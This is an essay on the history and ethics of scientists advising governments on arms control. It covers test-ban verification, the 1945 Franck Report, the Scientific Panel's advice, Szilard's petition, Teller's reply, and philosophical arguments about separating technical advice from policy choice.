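# Scientists as expert advisers in arms control, from the atomic bomb to AI

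## What scientific advisers do in arms control

Arms control means limiting the testing, building, deployment or use of weapons, either by agreement between states or by one state acting alone. Scientists have advised governments and the public on it since 1945, when the physicists and chemists of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that produced the first atomic bombs, began to argue about what should happen to the weapon they had made. Later advisers have dealt with nuclear testing, missile defence, weapons that pick their own targets and, most recently, advanced AI. The technical part of the work is fairly easy to describe, and most of the disputes have been about how far beyond it an adviser may go.

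### Arms control and verification

The term "arms control" came into use in the early 1950s. According to the encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Disarmament*, academic specialists on nuclear strategy preferred it to "disarmament", which seemed to them imprecise and carried utopian expectations. The most widely used definition was written in 1961 by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, whom Michael Krepon quotes in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). They began by observing that enemies also have interests in common. Both want to avoid a war that neither side wants, both bear the costs and risks of the arms competition, and both would suffer less if any war that broke out stayed limited.

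Arms control in this sense does not have to shrink anyone's arsenal. Henry Kissinger, writing at about the same time, thought that both sides should build retaliatory forces that could survive an attack, because neither would then gain by striking first. Strategists call this condition strategic stability.

Arms control can arguably include measures that one state takes by itself. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped nuclear testing unilaterally, and in 1992 the US Congress imposed a moratorium on American tests for as long as other countries also refrained. The physicist Frank von Hippel, in *Not just Oppenheimer* (2024), treats both as steps toward a test-ban treaty. Another encyclopedia entry, *Arms Control and Arms Race*, calls unilateral arms control "an oxymoron", on the ground that arms control is a relationship between parties. That definition seems too strict, because it would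 exclude a good part of the history.

Parties to an arms control agreement use verification to check whether the others are keeping to it. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), defines verification as gathering and analysing information to judge compliance. Monitoring is only the gathering of information.

The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not yet come into force, would prohibit all nuclear explosions. A worldwide network of seismic and other stations supplies the monitoring data, but the treaty's organisation does not declare that a particular tremor was a bomb. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) explains that the member states make that judgement. Each government therefore needs experts of its own, or others it trusts, to advise it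 on what the data show.

Imperfect verification can still be useful, because a government tempted to cheat can never be certain of going unnoticed, and UNIDIR considers that uncertainty a deterrent in itself. How good the system must be depends on how dangerous a violation would be and how much warning the other parties need to respond. A seismologist can estimate the smallest explosion that a network would detect, but that expertise does not extend to judging how much undetected cheating a country can tolerate.

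### The technical questions

Officials considering a limit on a weapon need to know what the weapon can do, whether inspectors or instruments could detect a violation, and what their side would give up by accepting the limit.

A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences took up such questions in its 2002 study of the test-ban treaty. The Senate had refused to approve the treaty in 1999 after a debate full of technical claims. General John Shalikashvili, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff who was then advising the president on the treaty, asked the panel to examine those claims. The study's executive summary, which appears in the Arms Control Association's *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, first considers whether the United States could stay confident in its warheads without ever exploding one. The panel thought it could, provided that the weapons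 laboratories kept enough money and enough good people. Most past tests had served to develop new designs, and nobody had ever identified a need to test stockpiled weapons periodically. But without explosions, the laboratories could not certify new warhead designs with their usual confidence unless they went back to earlier, simpler types.

The panel found that monitors could identify any explosion with a yield of 1 kiloton or more if the tester made no special effort to hide it. (Yield is the energy released, measured in kilotons or megatons of TNT.) For underground tests in hard rock across Europe, Asia, North Africa and North America, the threshold was 0.1 kilotons. The seismic signal from a 0.1-kiloton test in hard rock could also come from a test of roughly 1 kiloton in deep dry sediment or 0.01 kilotons in waterlogged ground.

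A tester can also try to conceal an explosion by firing the bomb in a large underground cavity, which weakens the signal. Participants in the debate often said this technique, called decoupling, reduced the signal seventyfold. The panel pointed out that this factor came from a single test of about 0.4 kilotons, and that the practical difficulties grow sharply with yield.

The panel also considered what a weapon, or in this case a weapons test, could do for a country that cheated. It concluded that countries with little experience of bomb design could not learn much from tests small enough to escape notice, and that experienced nuclear powers might hide some small tests but would gain little from them.

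These answers depend on one another. A detection threshold of 1 kiloton means little until someone works out what a state could achieve with a half-kiloton test. That depends on how warheads work, which is mostly secret.

### Why the weapon builders came first

Because of secrecy, nearly everyone who could have answered such questions in 1945 had worked on the bomb. The historian Sarah Bridger (2011), in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, describes the Manhattan Project physicists and chemists as a small elite whose knowledge of the atomic nucleus gave them access to policymakers and military leaders that no other scientists had. A president who wanted a second opinion had to get it from another member of the same group, and the public had no good way of checking either opinion.

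Weapons scientists continued to advise on arms control long after the war. The 2002 panel included three former directors of US weapons laboratories, and the copy of its report published by the Acronym Institute also lists Seymour Sack, a former warhead designer at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory. The panel probably could not have judged the reliability of ageing warheads without people like Sack. It put part of its analysis in a classified annex.

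The scientists who built nuclear weapons were never disinterested advisers, because they brought their own sense of duty along with their expertise. According to Bridger, many felt that having created the weapons gave them a special duty to press for controls. Others thought it was their duty to continue developing them.

People without security clearances first made headway where they could find evidence outside the laboratories. Atmospheric tests scattered radioactive material around the world. A community project in St. Louis collected 320,000 baby teeth, which could be analysed without a clearance, and found easily measurable amounts of strontium-90, a fission product that the body takes up much as it does calcium. Seismic waves also cross borders, which is one reason university seismologists became so important in the test-ban debates.

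### Insiders and outsiders

An insider adviser is a scientist who advises a government in confidence, usually with a security clearance. An outside expert speaks or works on a weapons question without an official advisory post. The insider can read the classified record and reach decision-makers before they decide. In return, the insider keeps quiet in public and serves only as long as the government wishes.

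Two scientists who opposed atmospheric testing show how advising from inside government differs from campaigning outside it. Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of Soviet thermonuclear weapons, told the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev in 1961 that most of the planned high-yield tests were unnecessary. As Sakharov remembered it, Khrushchev replied that he would be a jellyfish if he listened to people like that. Few outsiders knew of the exchange. Linus Pauling, an American chemist with no such position to protect, had by then worked with allies to gather the signatures of 11,000 scientists on a public petition against the tests. He could speak more freely, but in 1960 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed him and asked whether Communists had helped. Von Hippel counts both men among the scientists who tried to change nuclear policy from their different positions, and both later won the Nobel Peace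 Prize.

An adviser who loses an argument inside government can resign quietly or make the case in public. George Kistiakowsky, a veteran adviser who opposed the Vietnam War, helped design an electronic barrier against North Vietnamese infiltration because he hoped it would calm the fighting. According to Bridger, he watched military leaders use the work for the opposite purpose and then resigned quietly. Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe went public. While serving as senior government advisers, they published a 1968 article in *Scientific American* explaining how an attacker could defeat the planned American missile defences with decoys and other countermeasures. The article allowed members of Congress who had no access to the confidential advice to follow the argument.

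Going public harmed the advisory system as well as individual advisers. When a handful of presidential advisers openly opposed projects that Richard Nixon wanted, he dismantled the White House committee structure through which they had served.

The United States has secret means of detecting nuclear tests that outperform the international network, but the National Research Council notes that classification may limit their use in diplomacy. An adviser with access to this secret evidence may be sure that a test took place but unable to show the best evidence to a foreign government or to a sceptical colleague without access.

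### Advice and advocacy

The same 2012 study, an update of the 2002 one, gives an example of advice about consequences and the conditions they depend on. The committee judged that the United States could maintain a safe and reliable nuclear stockpile for the foreseeable future without explosive tests, if the work had sufficient resources and a national commitment. The committee said that its report dealt with technical issues, which should inform the policy question of whether the treaty was in the national interest.

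The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on arms control, summarised the result differently in *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, writing that the advances described in the study left "no technical reason not to participate in the treaty". This wording treats participation as the default and expects opponents to give a reason against it, although it looks like a paraphrase of the study. A senator could accept every finding in the study and still vote against the treaty, perhaps because he doubted that Congress would keep funding the laboratories, or because he wanted new warheads. Telling that senator to vote for the treaty anyway would be advocacy, which is not dishonest but needs premises that the technical study did not supply.

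Advisers can make recommendations without taking sides on a policy decision. The 2012 committee, for example, urged the United States to support completing the international monitoring network whether or not the treaty ever came into force. That advice was useful whatever the United States decided about the treaty. Some questions don't allow such advice, and people disagree about whether advisers should then make a recommendation at all.

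### The American advisory bodies

Four US institutions recur in this history:

- The General Advisory Committee was the panel of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear development after the war.
- The President's Science Advisory Committee brought scientists into the White House under Dwight Eisenhower, after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, and lasted until Nixon dismantled the system.
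- JASON is a group of mostly academic scientists who study defence problems for the government, many of them secret; its early subjects included ways of enforcing a test ban.
- The National Academies are private institutions that assemble expert panels, often at the government's request, and publish most of what the panels find. The National Research Council has carried out many of their studies.

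### Gilpin's three schools

The atomic scientists disagreed about policy despite their shared technical education. In *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1962), the political scientist Robert Gilpin sorted them into three schools, which Charles Ferguson describes in a Federation of American Scientists essay of the same name.

The control school put international control of nuclear weapons ahead of everything else. Its members included Pauling and the physicist Philip Morrison. Gilpin traced the school to a report that scientists in Chicago sent to the Secretary of War in June 1945.

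The finite containment school emerged as scientists lost hope that the Soviet Union would soon accept controls. By the late 1940s, a number of them had concluded that the United States needed nuclear weapons to contain the Soviet Union. They wanted a limited arsenal and kept looking for an agreement. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first bombs, belonged to this school, as did Bethe later. Its views overlapped with those of the control school. In September 1947, Oppenheimer still praised the control proposals as sound, but he told the National War College that the basis for any such agreement with the Soviets was disappearing.

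Edward Teller, a leading figure in developing the hydrogen bomb, and Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, belonged to the infinite containment school. They believed that arms control could work only in a completely open world. They also believed that the arms race would continue until the political conflict behind it was settled, and that the United States had to stay in the race until then.

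The first major split among scientific advisers came in 1949 and 1950, over whether to develop the hydrogen bomb. The finite containment scientists on the General Advisory Committee argued that a decision not to build it would show that the United States sincerely wanted to end the arms race. They were technical advisers, but their argument was about how Soviet leaders would interpret the decision.

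Decoupling, the use of a large cavity to muffle an underground test, is an even clearer case. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* (1962), the historian Herman Wolk observed that scientists on all sides accepted the theory behind it. Bethe nonetheless favoured a test ban. He had negotiated alongside Soviet scientists at Geneva, believed that they were sincere, and thought the political advantages worth the risk. Teller held that nobody could police or enforce such a treaty, and that signing it would make American security depend on Russian truthfulness. Wolk worked at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which would have delivered the bombs, and he clearly found the arms controllers too trusting. His main observation holds despite that bias. The two physicists disagreed about Soviet intentions and about which risk was worse, and no calculation of cavity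 size would have settled that disagreement.

But the facts were not always so well agreed. *Blind to Reality*, William Davidon's hostile review of Gilpin's book, complained that Gilpin had passed over disputes about the seismic data. Earlier claims had put the seismic effects of explosions in salt at two and a half times smaller than in rock, but later findings, Davidon wrote, made them two and a half times larger. The estimate had changed by a factor of about six in a debate where the strength of the signal was the central issue. Some of the disagreement between the schools was therefore about how much weight to put on thin evidence, which is harder to classify as either science or politics.

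Davidon also objected that Gilpin put everyone whose views he wished to dismiss into the control school, from the physicist Leo Szilard to outright pacifists. Robert Levine, in *Mixing Science with Politics*, was much kinder to the book but noticed that Gilpin's own position on the test ban was closer to Teller's than to Bethe's, and that Gilpin had not said so. The omission was somewhat awkward because Gilpin argued that experts cannot in practice keep technical analysis apart from political choice. His remedy, as Levine reports it, was for both the scientist and the official to recognise openly that the scientist speaks partly as an expert and partly as a well-informed citizen.

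Candour does not determine which scientists are invited to advise. Davidon insisted that people other than the scientists decided which of them took part in policy and when anyone listened. *Containing science*, a history of the American state's dealings with its scientific critics, supports his claim. When opponents of nuclear weapons argued on strictly technical grounds, the government promoted the equally technical objections of scientists who supported the weapons. Officials could therefore, to a fair extent, determine the advice they received by choosing between scientists such as Bethe and Teller.

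## The atomic scientists divide over their role, 1945

In June and July 1945, while the atomic bomb was still secret, Manhattan Project scientists disagreed in writing about whether they should have a say in its use. The argument began at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, whose staff had built the first reactor and developed the chemistry for extracting plutonium. By 1945 they had finished most of their work, while Oppenheimer's staff at Los Alamos were still racing to assemble the bombs, and few there asked whether they should go on. *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb* (Byers, 2002) describes how younger scientists in Chicago organised seminars on the future of atomic energy, although the Army had ordered them to meet only in groups of two or three.

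Officials were already well on the way to a decision. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, had set up the Interim Committee, a small group of officials and science administrators, to advise President Harry Truman on atomic policy. On 31 May its members agreed that the best target would be a war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses. On 1 June they recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible. Four physicists advised them as a Scientific Panel: Oppenheimer, Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory. Compton told his senior staff about the committee, but Byers thinks he did not tell them what it was going to recommend. If she is right, the Chicago scientists did not know how close officials were to a decision.

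### The Franck Report

James Franck, a refugee from Germany and a Nobel laureate in physics, chaired a committee of seven at the laboratory that included Leo Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg. Eugene Rabinowitch drafted the committee's report and later credited Franck and Szilard with its emphasis on not using the bomb against Japan.

Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945), in *The Franck Report, June 11, 1945*, began by saying they did not "presume to speak authoritatively on problems of national and international policy". But for five years they had been among the few citizens who knew of a grave danger to their country and to every other, and they thought this obliged them to speak. The committee thought atomic scientists could not disclaim responsibility for how others used their discoveries, as earlier scientists could, because the danger was much greater and science could promise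 no adequate defence.

The scientists forecast an arms race because the basic physics was common knowledge, and Soviet scientists had understood its implications by 1940. They also reasoned that a country covering a fifth of the world's land was very unlikely to lack uranium. They thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to draw level. General Leslie Groves, the Army officer in charge of the project, was more hopeful about a monopoly. Wellerstein (2012) writes in *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)* that Groves was secretly trying to gain control of the world's supplies of the necessary ores. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima, so the scientists had judged this better than Groves.

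The Franck Report was less accurate about the weapon itself. It predicted a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT in about ten years, but the plutonium bomb that Los Alamos tested five weeks later had roughly that yield. The error affected the report's advice, because it argued that the first bombs would be small and inefficient and might well fail to break Japan's will to resist.

Franck's committee did not think that a larger arsenal would protect the United States. An enemy afraid of falling behind might strike first, perhaps by hiding bombs in American cities and setting them off together. Without an international agreement, the only protection the committee could think of was to scatter industry and population until no 500 square miles of the country was worth attacking. They admitted that this would be staggeringly difficult, and raised it to show what the country would face if no agreement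 was reached.

The Franck Report based its recommendation about Japan on political judgments as well as this forecast. It argued that every great power had reason to fear atomic war, so only mistrust stood in the way of an agreement to prevent it. A country that had secretly built such a weapon and used it without warning would find it hard to win trust. The report therefore proposed showing the bomb first to representatives of the United Nations, then the wartime alliance, in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could still use it against Japan afterwards if the allies and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum.

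Franck's committee also thought that if international control looked unlikely, even a demonstration might be a mistake, because it would start the arms race early. In that case, they thought the United States would do better to keep the bomb secret and extend its lead, since new production methods could give it a substantial stockpile in five or six years. They allowed an exception if the government would not fund the work properly without a demonstration. Their advice on whether to show the bomb therefore depended on the prospects for diplomacy, a subject on which they had just disclaimed authority. Some of their political premises were poor, such as their claim that Russia and China valued human life less than Western peoples did.

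Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's account, *The Franck Report* (2017), says that an aide falsely told him Stimson was away, and that Franck left the report with an assistant. In a covering memo, Compton complained that the committee had overlooked the lives the bomb would probably save. This was unfair, because the committee had mentioned saving American lives and argued that other losses might outweigh this benefit.

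Compton's other complaint is harder to dismiss. He argued that without wartime use the world would have no adequate warning of what the next war would be like. Von Hippel and Yoshida (2016), in *Why the United States did not demonstrate the Bomb's power*, have some sympathy for the Franck Report but concede that a demonstration might not have produced as strong a taboo as the horror of two destroyed cities.

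Nobody is certain that Stimson read the report, but his assistant, George Harrison, summarised its main arguments for him in a memo of 26 June, which is included in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*, a collection of declassified documents (Burr, 2005). Rabinowitch remembered feeling surrounded by "a kind of soundproof wall" because no reaction ever came from Washington.

### The Scientific Panel's report

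Stimson asked the Scientific Panel for its view, and on 16 June Oppenheimer signed a two-page reply for the four members, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons, June 16, 1945* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945). They wrote that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They ended, in the next paragraph, by saying that as scientists they had "no claim to special competence" in solving the political, social and military problems presented by atomic power.

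Very little of the Scientific Panel's advice in June 1945 was technical. Its members started from the moral premise that they had an obligation to the nation to use the weapons to save American lives. They also gave diplomatic advice, recommending that the United States tell Britain, Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it and invite suggestions for cooperation. Their conclusion that there was "no acceptable alternative to direct military use" depended on a judgment about what was acceptable, on which physicists have no special knowledge.

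One of the panel's statements, that it could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war", did have a technical part. A physicist can estimate how bright an explosion would be, how far away people could see it, and what damage it would leave for inspectors to find. But predicting whether the sight of it would make the Japanese government surrender requires knowledge of that government.

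The panel gave no sign of having worked through even the physical part. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), in *Martian perspectives*, writes that the project's scientists put great effort into making the bombs deadlier and none at all into working out how one might end the war without bloodshed. Von Hippel and Yoshida attempted some of that analysis seventy-one years later, for two kinds of demonstration that the panel probably discussed:

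- **A night explosion over Tokyo Bay.** The bay is about 15 kilometres across, so a bomb over the middle would have spared the land. But the fireball would have reached its brightest after about 1.5 seconds and faded to a tenth of that by about 8 seconds. Only a few officials would have happened to see it, it might have blinded anyone looking straight at it, and it would have left no lasting evidence of destruction.
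- **An explosion over forested mountains within 50 kilometres of Tokyo.** People in the capital could have seen the flash, and an area of burned and flattened trees 3 kilometres across would have remained for anyone to inspect.

Von Hippel and Yoshida think that the forest explosion might have done as much to end the war as bombing two distant cities. Their analysis is only a sketch, but it suggests that the panel gave up on the idea too early.

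Franck's committee had proposed showing the bomb to allied governments to make postwar control possible, but the panel judged the demonstration as a way of making Japan surrender. The panel did tell Stimson that their colleagues disagreed, and that those who favoured a demonstration feared for future negotiations. Stimson had also invited a policy answer by asking for their comments on "the initial use of the new weapon".

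The report probably changed little at the time, because the Interim Committee had already made its recommendation. The committee sided with the panel on 21 June and again advised using the bomb without warning, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the Atomic Archive website. Ralph Bard, a committee member and the Under Secretary of the Navy, then changed his mind and wrote on 27 June that the United States should give Japan a preliminary warning.

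The panel's words were more useful to the government after the war. Critics had begun to question the bombings, and Stimson defended them in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (*Harper's Magazine*, 1947). He quoted the panel at length, although he wrote that he had reached his own conclusion independently. Gest's *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb* reproduces the quotation, which ends with the words "direct military use". It omits the panel's disclaimer of special competence, which came in the next paragraph of the report. A magazine reader could easily have taken the passage for a scientific finding that nothing short of an attack would have ended the war.

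### Szilard's petition

Szilard had helped start the project by drafting the letter Albert Einstein sent to President Franklin Roosevelt in 1939. By July 1945 he no longer expected to stop the bombing of Japanese cities, but he wanted scientists to put their opposition on record.

Leo Szilard wrote a first version of a petition to Truman on 3 July. In *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, Szilard (1945) called atomic bombs a means for "the ruthless annihilation of cities" and said that American aircraft were already attacking Japan by methods that Americans had condemned when Germany used them against England. He asked the president not to use atomic bombs in the present phase of the war, and 59 people at the Chicago laboratory signed the petition.

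Szilard then rewrote the text to win more support. The 17 July version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), left out the comparison with German bombing and accepted that the United States might in some circumstances be forced to use the bomb. The signers now asked Truman not to use it unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan, knowing them, had refused to surrender. In that case, they wanted him to decide in light of all the moral responsibilities involved.

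Neither version proposed a demonstration. In a 1960 interview that Byers quotes, Szilard said he had never thought a demonstration was the real issue. He thought forcing a surrender by threatening violence was as immoral as using violence, and he believed the United States should have negotiated.

Seventy people in Chicago signed the final version of Szilard's petition, including Szilard and the physicist Eugene Wigner. Many of the others were junior chemists, biologists and research assistants. Howard Gest, who signed at the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, later counted 67 Oak Ridge signatures in the National Archives. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer persuaded Teller not to circulate the petition.

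Szilard (1945) explained his reasons to colleagues in *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*. He conceded that the petition had little chance of changing anything, but argued that the project's scientists had less excuse for silence than ordinary Germans, since they risked only the displeasure of their superiors. Many of his colleagues blamed those Germans for not protesting against their government's acts, even though protesting would have put their life and liberty at risk. He regarded the people who had worked on atomic power as a cross-section of the public, and wrote that the public's ignorance increased their responsibility because only they knew enough to take a position.

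Colleagues pressed Szilard to send the petition through official channels, and he handed it to Compton on 19 July. Groves arranged for it to pass from Compton to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, then to himself, and finally to Stimson's office. Gest found that it arrived there on 1 August, while Truman was still in Europe, and that Harrison put it in the secret file. Truman never saw it, although Nichols had recommended sending it on to him, partly because Nichols thought this would help control scientists with political ideas and keep them to the proper channels.

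Szilard's superiors were displeased, and the signers may have taken a greater risk than he had told them. After the war, someone in the project drew up lists that divided the signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and often recorded when they had left their jobs. In his notes to the petition, Gene Dannen plausibly infers that officials used the lists to retaliate, though the lists do not prove it.

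### Teller's reply

After discussing the matter with Szilard, Teller wrote to him in early July to explain why he would do nothing. In *Edward Teller's Reply to Szilard's Request*, Teller (1945) did not claim a clear conscience. He wrote that the work was so terrible that no amount of protest would save their souls, and that he had joined it because the problems interested him. If Szilard convinced him that the work was wrong, he would stop, but he did not think he would start protesting.

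His first reason was that he saw no chance of outlawing any single weapon, because countries in a real conflict would use any decisive weapon regardless of what they had signed. His second was that the only hope was to get rid of war, and for that the public had to learn what the bomb could do. He thought using it in combat might even be the best way to teach them.

Teller's main point was that the accident that scientists had built the bomb "should not give us the responsibility of having a voice" in its use. He thought that responsibility had to pass to the people as a whole, who could take it up only if they knew the facts. Teller felt entitled to act only to lift the secrecy, at least on the broad issues, and he understood that the government would do this as soon as the military situation allowed.

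Teller sent Oppenheimer a copy with a note saying he believed it agreed with Oppenheimer's views, at least in the main points. That makes it a little hard to accept his later claims that he had opposed the bombing of Hiroshima. Wellerstein thinks they describe a history Teller may have wished were true.

### The two positions under secrecy

Szilard's argument rests on the secrecy of the bomb and does not require physicists to have better moral judgement than other people. Normally a citizen can leave a public question alone and expect somebody else to raise the objections. In July 1945 the people in Congress, the churches or the newspapers who might have objected did not know about the bomb. If the scientists kept quiet, the president might never hear those objections. The potential harm was enormous, and Szilard thought that signing a petition required little of the scientists. Franck's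 committee could add that its members knew more than the officials about how long a monopoly would last.

Teller's argument is stronger than his remark about combat use suggests. Someone who can build a bomb has no better claim to decide on its use than a farmer, or a soldier waiting to invade Japan. But the scientist can reach the Secretary of War, and officials may mistake a scientist's opinion for a finding. A scientist who uses that access to promote a policy gets more say in the decision than other citizens. The public lacks the scientist's knowledge, so the scientist's duty is to share it. This is an early and rather pure version of the case for separating advice from decision.

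In the summer of 1945, though, Teller could not act on his principle, because secrecy kept him from telling the public what he knew. He accepted the secrecy for the time being and expected it to end when the military situation permitted, which in practice meant after the government had used the bomb. But his argument required the public to know before the decision. His silence also in effect favored military use, since the panel had already endorsed it and officials were hearing little else from scientists.

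Secrecy strengthened Szilard's sense of duty, but it also left him short of information. The signers asked the government to publish its surrender terms, which senior officials were then arguing about. Joseph Grew, the acting Secretary of State and a former ambassador to Japan, had told Truman in June that failing to clarify the emperor's future would prolong the war. Others feared that softer terms would encourage Japan to hold out. American codebreakers were also reading the Japanese foreign ministry's cables. Burr shows that historians still disagree about whether clearer terms would have brought an earlier surrender. The scientists in Chicago knew about the bomb but little about the wider war, and presumably nothing of the cables, so they were in a poor position to judge what clearer terms would achieve.

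Officials also used secrecy to hide the disagreement. When Szilard tried to publish his petition after Hiroshima, Groves had it reclassified as secret. An officer explained, in a letter also stamped secret, that readers might conclude there had been dissension in the project. The petition stayed classified until 1958. Rabinowitch got permission to publish the Franck Report in 1946, but only after censors removed several passages. Wellerstein found that some of the cuts had no technical justification. The censors removed the warning that this way of introducing the bomb might destroy the chances of an agreement. They also struck out another sentence so heavily that Wellerstein had to find the original to read it. That sentence appears to have expressed a fear that an unannounced attack might make other nations see the United States as "a nascent Germany".

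The Scientific Panel did not keep to its disclaimer for long. On 17 August, two days after Japan's surrender, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) told Stimson in *Letter from the Scientific Panel of the Interim Committee* that far more powerful weapons were likely and that they could devise no effective defence against them. They unanimously urged him to do everything possible to make future wars impossible. This was openly political advice, and Oppenheimer, who signed the letter, gave more of it for much of the next nine years. But the panel set out its technical conclusions first, so that Stimson could distinguish them from the political advice, and invited him to share the letter with the American people, neither of which it had done in June.

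Half a century later, Teller wrote in his memoirs that Szilard had been right that the bomb's builders bore a special responsibility, and Oppenheimer that they knew too little about the political situation. He now thought they should have worked out how to demonstrate the bomb over Tokyo and sent the plan to Truman. That was a job for physicists and engineers, and it would have left the choice with the president.

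## The argument for advising without choosing policy

Teller came to suggest leaving the choice to Truman, which fits a rule that advisers and officials have often invoked since. Under this rule, the adviser states the facts, the uncertainties and the likely consequences of each option, and the official chooses the policy. Scientists can still voice political opinions as citizens, but may not present them as expert advice.

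People defend separating advice from decisions on grounds of competence, democratic authority, trust and access. Some of these arguments are stronger than others, and they do not all support exactly the same rule.

### Four arguments for the rule

Knowing how a bomb works does not tell a physicist how a foreign government will react to a treaty. The Scientific Panel acknowledged this limit in June 1945 when it disclaimed special competence in political problems. Others soon used the point against the scientists, as Wang (2019) shows in *Controlled Exchanges*, a history of American and Chinese scientists' work on arms control. In 1946 the *New York Times* wrote that helping to make the bomb did not qualify a scientist "to map national policy or read the future". A group of scientists at Oak Ridge responded by asking who the experts on international affairs were, and where the evidence of their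 handiwork was.

The President's Science Advisory Committee had much the same argument in 1958, when it met to vote on a resolution that a nuclear test ban served the overall interests of the United States. Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore laboratory, objected that the matter was beyond the scientists' competence. Jerome Wiesner of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told him privately that he was right, but that nobody else was an expert on arms control either, and the president could ask anyone for advice on any subject.

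Wiesner had a point, because a president considering a test ban has to rely on somebody's guess about Soviet behaviour. But a guess from a science committee may carry more weight than the same guess from a diplomat, and Wiesner gave no reason why it should. The competence argument counts only against advisers who know little about politics, and some scientists learned a great deal about it over years of negotiating.

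The argument from democratic authority applies even to a scientist with excellent political judgement. Six days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the American government released a history of the bomb project by the physicist Henry Smyth. Smyth wrote that the questions raised by the new weapon were "not technical questions; they are political and social questions" (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine). The philosopher Gregor Betz states the general principle in *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013). He writes that in a democracy, legitimate institutions should set collective goals, rather than a handful of experts. He uses this principle to support the value-free ideal, which holds that scientists should not rely on moral or political values when they justify their findings.

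Hicks (2023) sets out a more formal version, which the philosopher Lusk reconstructed in 2021. It has two premises:

- No set of moral or political values should have undue influence on a democracy's coercive decisions.
- If such values play a role in the empirical case for a decision, they have undue influence on it.

The argument concludes that moral and political values should play no role in the empirical case. Its second premise, that advisers who use such values undermine democratic authority, is the weaker one. Suppose Congress has told a monitoring agency to tolerate many false alarms so that it misses few nuclear tests. A seismologist who applies that preference is using a value, but Congress chose it. Advisers put democratic authority at risk when they substitute their own preferences and officials cannot see or overrule them.

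Trust matters because opponents often have to use the same evidence. Senators who support a treaty and those who oppose it can all rely on an estimate of what the monitors would detect, provided they don't suspect the scientist of adjusting it. *Du Bois’ democratic defence of the value free ideal* attributes a similar argument to the American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois. He thought that scientists had to keep non-scientific values out of their reasoning, both to retain public trust and to allow the people best placed to use their findings to do so.

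Hicks (2023), in *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal*, doubts that this works. On almost any question someone can build a reasonable, sophisticated case for a different method or an alternative explanation, so a party with money and connections can nearly always find a credentialed expert to make it. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, who led the American side in technical talks at Geneva in 1959, similarly decided that the attempt to separate science from politics had essentially failed, because the scientists' disagreements matched their governments' interests. An adviser's restraint probably earns trust mainly where the other side can check the work.

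The argument from access is that scientists are more likely to keep their influence if they advise without choosing policy. A scientist who campaigns on one issue may lose the chance to advise on later ones. Before he dismantled the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1973, Nixon announced that "political people stay out of science and science people stay out of politics".

Scientists who take public positions on policy do not always lose access to officials. Garwin had attacked missile defence in *Scientific American*, yet Wang lists him among the scientists who informally advised Henry Kissinger on arms control under Nixon. Protecting access would also be a reason to withhold findings, since officials can resent an unwelcome finding as much as an unwelcome recommendation.

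### Wohlstetter's charge

In his 1963 essay "Scientists, Seers and Strategy", the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter accused scientists of lending technical authority to political judgements. He had worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Air Force. Wolk had made a milder complaint in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1962, writing that scientists' political advice "cannot be considered Olympian" and needed the same scrutiny as anyone else's.

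Wohlstetter's charge is more serious than a complaint about amateurs. An official can discount a physicist's opinion of Soviet intentions if the physicist presents it as an opinion, but may mistake it for a technical finding if it appears in the middle of a report on seismic detection.

Wohlstetter's later work suggests that Wiesner was too quick to say that nobody was an expert, because strategy involves factual questions that some people had studied. In *Is There A Strategic Arms Race? (II)*, Wohlstetter (1974) rejected the belief, which had spread after Sputnik, that American planners drove the arms race by always expecting larger Soviet forces than the Soviet Union went on to build and then preparing for something worse still. Anyone can test this claim by comparing old forecasts with later counts of Soviet forces, and a physicist has no advantage in doing so.

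The charge applies to scientists on every side. Teller argued that it was not the scientists' job to decide whether the United States should build a hydrogen bomb, but he then became the most forceful advocate of building one. Wang observes that everyone in these disputes tried to draw the line between technical and political questions to suit positions they had largely already settled on. The charge also applies to strategists, because their calculations too rest on guesses about what an adversary wants.

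### Inductive risk: Rudner and Jeffrey

Everything so far assumes that a careful adviser can finish the technical work before values come into it. The American philosopher Richard Rudner thought this was impossible. He set aside some familiar arguments, such as the observation that scientists have human biases or that choosing a research topic involves values, because a defender of value-free science can call those things external to science. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, instead argued from what scientists do when they reach a conclusion:

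1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. To accept one, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad it would be, ethically, to be wrong.
5. Scientists, as scientists, therefore make value judgements.

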